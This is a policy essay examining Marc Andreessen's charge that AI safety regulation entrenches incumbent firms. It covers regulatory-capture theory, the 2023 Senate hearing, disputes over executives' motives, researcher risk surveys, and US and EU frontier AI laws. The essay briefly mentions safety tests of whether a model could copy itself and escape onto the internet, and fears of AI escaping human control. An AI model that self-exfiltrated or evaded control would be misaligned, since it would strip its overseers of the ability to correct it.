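# "Government-protected cartel": Marc Andreessen's charge that AI safety regulation entrenches incumbents

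## What Andreessen argued in 2023

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist and co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm that backs AI startups. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he first warned that large AI companies were using fear of AI to obtain rules that would shut out smaller rivals. He said they wanted a "government-protected cartel". People in AI policy were still arguing about the charge at the end of 2026.

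The phrase combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that executives warn of catastrophe in order to protect their market. The second is that safety rules will favour the incumbents, here the established firms that build the most capable AI models. The third, on the ordinary meaning of "cartel", is that competitors have an agreement with each other. One claim can be true without the others, since an executive can be sincere about a danger and still profit from the rule that addresses it.

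### Capture, and the Baptists

Economists speak of regulatory capture when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler argued that control over who may enter the market is worth more to an industry with political influence than cash, because newcomers would arrive and share the cash. Industries therefore seek barriers to entry, which are costs or legal requirements that a newcomer must meet before it can compete. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

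Stigler's claim is stronger than his evidence. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and the deregulation of American airlines, trucking and telecommunications within a decade or so was hard to reconcile with his emphasis on entry barriers. They also show that capture is hard to detect, because a rule can serve both an industry and the public. Stigler found that states where railways made shorter hauls, and so competed more with trucks, set stricter limits on truck weight. He read this as the railways' influence. But long hauls are also more common in sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits.

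Stigler himself noted that politics sometimes favours small firms. The oil import quotas of 1959 were equal to 11.4 percent of daily input for the smallest refiners and 3.8 percent for the largest.

Andreessen took his terms from Bruce Yandle's article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared that he would get rid of them. He explained this as the result of a coalition, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws, and bootleggers support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. The regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

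Yandle's own example was Sunday closing, while Andreessen uses national Prohibition in the 1920s. A retelling by the Independent Institute ties the theory to both. The change of setting matters less than Yandle's view that the bootleggers do not always win. Much of his article asks when protective rules give way, and he lists new technology, shifts in costs and population, new information and changes inside the agencies. Microwave and satellite links, for instance, had weakened the case for AT&T's telephone monopoly. He ends by observing that saloons still exist and usually open on Sundays too. A later working paper, also titled *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), applies the theory to its author's own years in government. It finds that the pattern is universal but that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations.

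Andreessen's bootlegger also plays a different role from Yandle's. Yandle's bootlegger gains because the law closes every legal seller, whereas Andreessen's AI company is closer to the only bar in town that keeps its licence.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had proposed such a licence to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, three weeks before the essay. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman named a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, a set of safety tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape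 onto the internet, and independent audits. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

Altman also tried to limit the proposal's reach. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the rules should not stop smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. He said the threshold for a licence could depend on the computing power behind a model or, preferably, on what the model can do. He thought, for example, that a model able to help create new biological agents should need a licence. Elsewhere in the hearing, he said the scheme was not meant for the capabilities models had at the time.

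The testimony of the other two witnesses fits Andreessen's account somewhat less well. Christina Montgomery of IBM, clearly an incumbent, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and at first said no new agency was needed, though she softened this under questioning. Gary Marcus, a retired professor and critic of the industry, supported both the agency and the licence. He also feared a "technocracy combined with oligarchy". When Senator Cory Booker raised the same worry about concentration, Altman replied that only a few firms would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw a benefit in having fewer firms to watch, but thought there would be enough to give consumers a choice.

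### The argument of the essay

Andreessen begins by arguing that fear of AI is a moral panic, the latest of many waves of irrational fear set off by new technologies, from electric lighting to the internet. He grants that a moral panic may inflate a legitimate concern, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about.

Andreessen's Baptists are true believers in the dangers of AI ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation formed "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from startups and open source. He adds that some apparent Baptists are really Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. This stretches the category a good deal, because a researcher's salary is a reason to discount their claims but does not give them a market to protect.

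Andreessen's central claim is that the Bootleggers win. They get regulatory capture and insulation from competition, and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. His only evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. He then says that attacking motives is not enough, and turns to the dangers themselves. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He accepts only one of the five risks he considers, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI are enough to deal with it.

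Andreessen ends with a plan that follows from these arguments. Big AI companies should be allowed to build as fast as they can, but not to obtain protection from competition. Startups should get no government help and face no government-protected rivals. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Much of what people call open-source AI is more precisely open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run it. A licensing rule is hard to reconcile with this last proposal, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

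### What the conclusion needs

Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. The danger is exaggerated, and the claims behind the panic are wrong.
2. Many campaigners for regulation sincerely believe those claims.
3. Some chief executives support regulation because it would keep rivals out.
4. When both groups push for the same law, the executives get the version they want.
5. The rules on offer would burden newcomers more than incumbents.

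Andreessen hardly argues in the essay that compliance burdens small firms more than large ones, yet his prediction that regulation will entrench incumbents depends most on that claim. If compliance costs a startup a tenth of its budget and a giant a negligible share, the giant gains even if its chief executive's warnings about AI are sincere. Bad motives make this outcome more likely, because a firm that wants protection will lobby for the costlier version of a rule. The prediction doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen says as much when he writes that the Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

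If the danger from AI is real, some loss of competition might be worth accepting, as it is with medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views the blog Conversable Economist summarises in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), points out that large firms can more easily afford to prove a drug safe and effective than small innovators can, though requiring that proof may still do good on balance. To reject regulation because it will favour incumbents, Andreessen must also assume either that the danger is exaggerated or that captured rules deliver no safety worth having.

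The essay is inconsistent about whether its objection to regulation depends on the claims of AI risk being wrong. The Bootlegger passage implies that regulatory capture spoils a law even when its supporters are right about the danger. The plan objects more narrowly to a "government-protect cartel" [sic, as quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*] that owes its protection to "incorrect claims of AI risk". Read strictly, that wording leaves open what should happen if the claims are correct.

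In July, on a podcast that his own firm sponsors, Andreessen said that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", as Confino reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate A.I.* (2023). The firm declined to say which companies he meant. He said that to be in the AI business at all, a company would need large teams of lawyers and policy staff, former government employees, and the patience to go through compliance checklists. This description of how the barrier would work supplies the fifth premise missing from his earlier argument, and readers can check it against actual rules.

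In a statement to the Senate on 24 October 2023, Andreessen also called the cartel "government-protected" in writing, and he now described the claims of risk as "speculative" rather than "incorrect". The new description is easier to defend, because a speculative claim may turn out to be true. But it also makes the objection broader, since any warning about systems that nobody has built yet is speculative. The objection now covers almost every rule meant to prevent harm before it happens.

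Andreessen uses "cartel" loosely throughout. In competition law, the word refers to competitors who agree among themselves to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers. Andreessen describes firms that a law shields from newcomers. Such firms need not agree on anything, and could still undercut one another on price. There is precedent for this usage, since Stigler wrote just as loosely of an industry's "cartel policies" when he meant favours from the state. Still, nothing in Andreessen's 2023 argument shows an agreement between AI companies. Whether they might form a cartel in the legal sense only became a pressing question in 2026, when the companies discussed coordinating with one another.

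### Dodd-Frank as the test case

Andreessen argued that Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", that the big banks co-opted it, and that they are now "much, much larger". He is right that the big banks grew. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, the five largest American banks held just under 20 percent of domestic deposits in 2000 and nearly 40 percent at the end of 2014. Small banks' share of all bank assets fell from 20.7 percent to 18 percent in the four years after the act.

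But that share had stood at 30 percent at the start of 2000. Small banks lost roughly 3.5 percent of their share each year both before and after Dodd-Frank, but estimates that start from the financial crisis show the decline speeding up after 2010. Either way, much of the concentration came before the law, and growth alone can't show what the law did.

Studies of how compliance costs affect banks of different sizes give Andreessen more support. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business* starts from the fact that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on small banks and small loans. After 2010, small loans' share of business lending fell by 9 percentage points at larger banks and by twice as much at small banks. In *Did Dodd-Frank give us bigger banks?*, Treasury News Network describes work by the accounting professor Allison Nicoletti that links consolidation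 to compliance costs that begin above certain asset levels. Her work suggests that a size threshold may not be enough to protect small firms.

On the other side, Financial Planning's *Is Dodd-Frank Really Killing Community Banks?* cites a 2014 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation study that found little evidence of increased bank consolidation by then. The free-market institute AIER reports that the number of new banks fell from about 100 a year to 3, but it also cites two studies that found little effect on banks' costs or profits. Near-zero interest rates would have discouraged new banks in those years under any law. Dodd-Frank seems to have added to a trend already under way, though economists dispute how much.

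None of this shows that the big banks co-opted the act. The Baker Institute's *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* (2019) describes a law that was aimed at risk-taking by the largest banks but ended up applying many of its rules to small ones. Lobbying or careless drafting could have caused that, and small banks bear the same compliance costs either way.

If the danger is real, Andreessen's recommendation depends on the claim that captured rules bring no safety, and the banking example supports that claim least. Dodd-Frank and the international standards around it raised the capital that banks must hold from 4 to 8.5 percent. The Philadelphia Fed's *How Do Capital Requirements Impact Banking Sector Risks Taking* summarises a model of that change, in which fewer banks went out of business over the long run, but fewer new ones opened and the industry became more concentrated.

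## Are the warnings self-serving? The dispute over motive from 2023

Dodd-Frank is evidence of what can happen to a law, but it doesn't explain why an AI executive would ask for one. In 2023 Andreessen said little about motive except that some chief executives stood to make money. His firm would not say whom he meant, but within months other critics were naming executives.

### LeCun, Ng and Hinton, autumn 2023

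In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the end of October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and two days later the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

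That week Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that three chief executives, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear that AI could wipe out humanity because they would rather not compete with open source.

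Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, answered Ng by citing his own case. He had left Google that spring to speak freely about the threat, which someone in a big-company plot would be unlikely to do. LeCun more or less conceded this when he replied that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, were inadvertently helping firms that wanted to protect their business by banning open models. That makes Hinton one of Andreessen's Baptists, whose sincerity was not in dispute. The case against the three executives then rests mainly on their lobbying, which they would also have done if they were truly frightened.

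LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta released its main models as open weights and rules against open weights would have hurt it. Yet Meta signed a non-binding agreement at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. The article argues that a safety rule is not always regulatory capture, and notes that even challengers to the big firms were asking government to intervene. Their requests would be hard to explain if only incumbents stood to gain from rules.

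### The "true purpose" of regulation

In 2024, two members of Andreessen's firm, a16z, made the charge more bluntly in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. They wrote that the public argument for AI regulation is safety, but "the true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". They were responding to a new board set up to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure. None of its 22 members represented startups, which the firm calls "little tech", and the smallest organisation on it was worth about $1 billion. According to the op-ed, the AI companies on the board were all either among the world's largest companies or significantly funded by them, and all publicly favoured stronger regulation.

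Most of this evidence concerns access and advantage. The op-ed argues that startups, academics and hobbyists find onerous rules harder to meet, and that a large company can safely praise open source if it knows the requirements will apply once an open model becomes a competitive threat. As evidence of motive, it quotes the executives. Altman had called for monitoring the most powerful systems on the model of United Nations weapons inspections, and Hassabis had warned that an open model cannot be pulled back after release. A person who was sincerely worried would also say these things, and a released model is hard to recall regardless of who points it out.

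The history in the op-ed supports its case better. When Microsoft dominated operating systems, its leaders questioned the security of open-source rivals such as Linux, which its chief executive Steve Ballmer called "a cancer". So at least one large firm has used talk of security against open competitors before. But in the remarks the op-ed quotes, Microsoft's leaders disparage a rival product and never ask for a law. The op-ed also credits the open-source community's resistance with preserving the open internet, which means Microsoft failed, whereas in Andreessen's theory the Bootleggers win.

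### Sacks and Anthropic, October 2025

By 2025 the charge was coming from inside the government, where David Sacks, a venture capitalist like Andreessen, had become the White House's adviser on AI. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech about optimism and "appropriate fear". He compared advanced AI to a real creature in a dark room that people would prefer to think was a pile of clothes. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing.

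A week later, Amodei replied in a public statement that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to damage them. He also noted that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller developers. The point about customers is the weaker one because Andreessen's theory is about competitors, such as startups that train their own frontier models, rather than startups that build products on Anthropic's. The exemption is better evidence because anyone can check it in the law itself.

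Sacks cited nothing that would distinguish a strategy from a sincere belief. He was responding to a speech in which an executive described being afraid. If that counts as evidence of scheming, it is hard to see what an honest executive could say that wouldn't also count.

### Alexander's reply

The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies issued graver warnings and Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate in slowing AI progress. Critics on the left now made versions of the charge that Andreessen, a libertarian investor, had made in 2023. Cory Doctorow, a writer on technology and monopoly, came closest to Andreessen when he argued in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026) that the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and gain protection from China. Atal Ahmadzai, in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate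 Strategy?* (2026), accused corporations of orchestrating a panic to invite regulations that would protect existing power structures.

Others thought the companies' warnings were advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that saying a technology could destroy everyone also makes it seem worth a large investment, and that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) likewise argues that the warnings double as promotion.

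Alexander (2026), a blogger who takes the extinction risk seriously, separates the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and calls all of them "clearly false". The distinction matters because the stories predict different behaviour. A firm that wants to distract lawmakers from present harms would like fewer rules, while a firm seeking capture needs a rule to pass. Evidence that fear attracts investors therefore does little to support Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture.

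Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more. About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

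The survey dates from 2024, and Alexander was guessing when he said the numbers would probably be higher now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that question was about policy and did not produce a probability estimate.

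Grace explains her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from the very similar 2023 round. Only about 15 percent of the researchers she contacted took part, and alarmed people may have been keener to answer. However, the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent. Who answers can matter a great deal in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent on a similar question among the self-selected audience at a Harvard event.

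The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023 most versions of the extinction question produced a median of 5 percent and one produced 10, so the higher figure for 2024 may partly reflect which version Alexander cites. On one of the 5 percent versions the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace sees little reason to think these forecasts highly reliable. That matters a lot for estimating how dangerous AI is, but less for judging whether people with nothing to sell share the companies' fear, and many of them do. In 2023 the median was at least 5 percent among both industry and academic researchers, which supports Alexander but doesn't show that the two groups are equally worried.

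Alexander also cites individual researchers. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent, and Bengio has also turned to activism. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until he resigned, and his resignation makes him a good witness. LeCun, the third "godfather of AI", isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

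Warnings from people who left AI companies are even harder to explain as a sales pitch. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Andreessen could reply that Christiano and Kokotajlo founded organisations that depend on people taking the danger seriously, but that is not a very convincing explanation of why someone would risk $2 million.

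The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) don't closely follow commercial interest either. Amodei's is 10 to 25 percent, near Bengio's 20, while the highest come from longtime critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, at over 95 percent. This comparison calls for some caution, because a chief executive who put the chance of disaster at 95 percent would have trouble justifying the company's continued operation.

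**Warnings from before the companies.** Alexander's second argument bears more directly on the executives. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. Altman also described superintelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in early 2015, months before he and others announced OpenAI, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

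This is strong evidence against the idea that the executives invented the danger to protect their market, because they had no market at the time. It is weaker evidence about what their companies want now, as Alexander's own account of OpenAI shows. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that might eventually work with an international body to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win. If the coalition had been a scheme for commercial advantage, Brockman should have supported it. But Alexander says that Brockman's pro-business faction usually defeated Amodei's, so a sincere founder may have little say in what a company lobbies for.

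Alexander's remaining argument is that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". This argument has considerable merit when applied to regulatory capture, because the plan works only if lawmakers believe the warning and then restrict newcomers while leaving the firms that issued it alone. Frightened lawmakers might just as well stop the leading firms, which have the most to lose, and Sandle's survey suggests that many researchers would approve.

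The argument is weaker against the claim that the warnings are hype. Jacobin observes that the warnings haven't hurt business, which is some reason to doubt that they are commercial suicide, though the products were improving over the same period and would have drawn investors anyway. Even if a deliberate plot would be foolish, a firm can benefit from a warning that it never planned as a tactic.

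### What sincerity leaves open

Andreessen's theory already includes sincere Baptists, so the survey and the resignations mostly confirm what he had already granted. The early record of Amodei and Altman is a bigger problem for him, because it suggests that the people he would call Bootleggers are also Baptists. Yandle gives the two roles to different people. When one person believes in the danger and also profits from the remedy, asking about motive won't settle much, and it is more useful to ask what the proposed rule does.

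Some critics now make arguments that would stand even if everyone involved were honest. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related point against another of Alexander's essays, which defended a plan for safety-minded companies to build powerful AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safer before rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin compares this plan with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering case for building it first, and concludes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". Buterin himself takes the danger seriously, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that he puts it at 10 percent.

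None of this makes the warnings false. The chance that an AI system escapes human control depends on the system and the people running it, not on whether Anthropic would profit from a licensing law.

### The accuser's interests

If a financial interest discredits a warning, it should discredit a reassurance too. In the op-ed, a16z says it has met with thousands of startups building on open models and invested billions of dollars in companies that sell to the Pentagon. Lighter regulation would help many of these companies. But not all of the firm's investments give it a reason to favour small challengers. It has backed Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, but also Elon Musk's xAI, which trains frontier models.

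Andreessen has also sat on Meta's board for years. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, so the opponents of these rules include one of the largest technology companies in the world. His tie to Meta is awkward for the "Little Tech Agenda". Under that agenda, he and his partner Ben Horowitz announced in July 2024 that they would support any candidate who backed startups on policy, and they chose Donald Trump. The slogan has since spread beyond their firm, and Zvi's *AI #138 Part 2* quotes reporting that by 2025 an industry group was running advertisements urging California lawmakers to "stand with Little Tech".

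Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the agenda "always rang hollow". In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), he calls Meta "the most anti-little tech company around" and argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access. He cites their podcast, on which they complained that President Biden would not meet them and described a three-hour dinner with Trump. Andreessen read out Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Horowitz said it sounded like a good plan.

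The board seat is a plain conflict of interest. But Masnick's claim that the complaint "was never about *policy*" goes beyond his evidence, much as the op-ed's claim about a "true purpose" goes beyond its own. Investors who sincerely thought the order would harm startups would also have sought meetings and welcomed a promise to repeal it.

Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, is more careful about motive. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* discusses a podcast from late 2025 on which Andreessen asked whether a few companies might end up controlling everything, and answered that AI was proving "hyperdemocratizing" because it had some 600 million users. Wright objects that wide adoption would give the owners of AI their power. The answer is also odd given Andreessen's 2023 warning about a cartel, since a cartel can have any number of customers. Wright doubts that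 Andreessen is consciously dishonest. He prefers the explanation in Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

Wright applies the same suspicion to Anthropic. The company had reported that Chinese state actors used its model Claude in a cyberespionage campaign, and had also cited the Chinese threat as a reason for Washington to support large AI companies. Wright notes a cybersecurity professor's criticism that the report lacked the fine detail of the best incident reports, and says such detail would be especially welcome from a company with that interest. He doesn't conclude that the report was false.

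## Do safety rules favour large firms? From licensing proposals to the laws of 2025

A safety rule's effect on competition depends on how much it costs a newcomer. As with Dodd-Frank, much of that cost is fixed, since a developer needs lawyers, security staff and a testing programme whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

In a hypothetical example, compliance costs every AI developer $2 million a year. That is 20 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million, and 0.01 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Legislators can spare the smaller firm by setting a threshold of computing power, spending or revenue below which the rule does not apply. If the rule exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, a firm at the threshold pays 0.4 percent of its revenue. That is still forty times the share paid by the $20 billion firm, but it is unlikely to bankrupt anyone. However,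 a firm that reaches the threshold takes on the full cost at once, and Nicoletti's research on Dodd-Frank linked this kind of jump to bank consolidation.

For firms that train the largest models, compliance costs little compared with their other expenses. If a training run costs $100 million, a $2 million compliance bill adds 2 percent. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that incumbents often write the rules and that the resulting guardrails "double as moats". But it also says that a handful of firms increasingly control the data and computing power that a frontier model needs. These requirements and the cost of training already made up most of the barrier to new firms before any law was passed.

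### The case for licensing, and Howard's reply

A licence could be a much higher barrier than the cost of compliance, because the government can refuse to grant one. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made a detailed case for considering licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), two months after Altman asked the Senate for them. The contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and that models spread quickly through theft or open release. A licence lets a regulator check a model before release, as regulators do with new drugs, while fines come only after the harm.

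The paper also considers licences for training, because thieves could take a model before its release, or a company could use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. One precedent is that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before testing. But the paper holds that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the AI systems of 2023.

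Anderljung and colleagues raise the capture objection themselves. They warn that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that a regulator that relies on industry for expertise may come to share its positions. Their remedies include subsidies for smaller developers, independent experts, a waiting period before officials can join the companies they regulated, and powers to stop abuses of market dominance. These remedies are sensible, but a captured government would have little reason to adopt them.

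Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, answered the paper the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than a computer or a pen, so a developer who must guarantee safety can only keep the model private and sell access through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full version and can use it to build the next model faster, so their lead grows. Licensing adds to this because a newcomer must get permission before building anything as good as the current best model, and because the licensing board becomes very valuable to capture.

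Howard's argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives. It doesn't depend on compliance costs either, so subsidies for small firms would not answer it. Its weak point is that OpenAI already kept GPT-4 private in 2023, when no law required it to. Commercial secrecy and the cost of training produce much of the concentration he describes, and licensing would mainly affect those who want to release their models openly. Howard also argues that the controls would fail, since models are easy to steal and any large company could spend about $100 million to train its own. In that case the licensed firms would have more rivals than he assumes in his main argument, though perhaps undesirable ones.

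Howard would regulate how people use AI but not how they develop it, arguing that a model nobody uses can't hurt anyone. The points about theft and internal use partly answer this. A rule on use that spares developers could also easily burden more small firms than a licence would, because far more small firms use models than train them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so, because they raise costs for businesses that adopt AI and so discourage adoption.

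### Who the laws cover

None of the main American bills that followed created a licence of the kind Altman had proposed. California's SB 1047 came closest. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The version the legislature passed covered models that cost over $100 million to train, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). It required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before training such a model. The entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also lists annual audits and a new regulatory board.

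Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The bill protected startups by covering only the largest and most expensive models, but Newsom objected to this limit in his veto message, arguing that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year later. It defines a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier developer", and one that also has over $500 million in annual revenue as a "large frontier developer". Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have added outside audits from 2030, but the final law omitted them. SB 53 also set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research, which would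 lower a barrier to entry if built.

Amodei has defended the law by saying that it exempts smaller developers. It does exempt them from the heaviest duties, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report with each model. Companies that never use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including nearly all startups, have no duties under these provisions.

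New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Hochul said at the signing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed those changes in March 2026. They replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

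The change from a spending test to a revenue test favours well-funded newcomers over established firms. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would have counted as a large developer under the spending test but does not under the revenue test. This advantage disappears if an established firm controls the newcomer, because the law then adds their revenues together.

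One clause in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, looks like licensing, because no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not whether a model is safe. Large developers also pay for the regulator in "pro rata shares", though the funding clause doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If each firm paid an equal amount, the smallest would again pay the most relative to its income.

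The European Union's AI Act has no revenue exemption from its strictest model rules. Those rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, undergo annual audits, report incidents within 72 hours | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
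| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration, a share of the regulator's costs, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
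| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |

New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive law by September, but all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

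### Open weights, modified models and moving thresholds

A revenue exemption does little to address Andreessen's other concern, open-weight models. SB 1047 alarmed open-weight developers because it required them to be able to shut down their models, and they can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The bill's sponsor later limited the requirement to copies the developer controls. The amended RAISE Act is easier to reconcile with open release. It requires large developers to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, and it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy and modify. But a large company that publishes its weights must still assess catastrophic risks from a model it can't monitor or withdraw, so the law may discourage open release without forbidding it.

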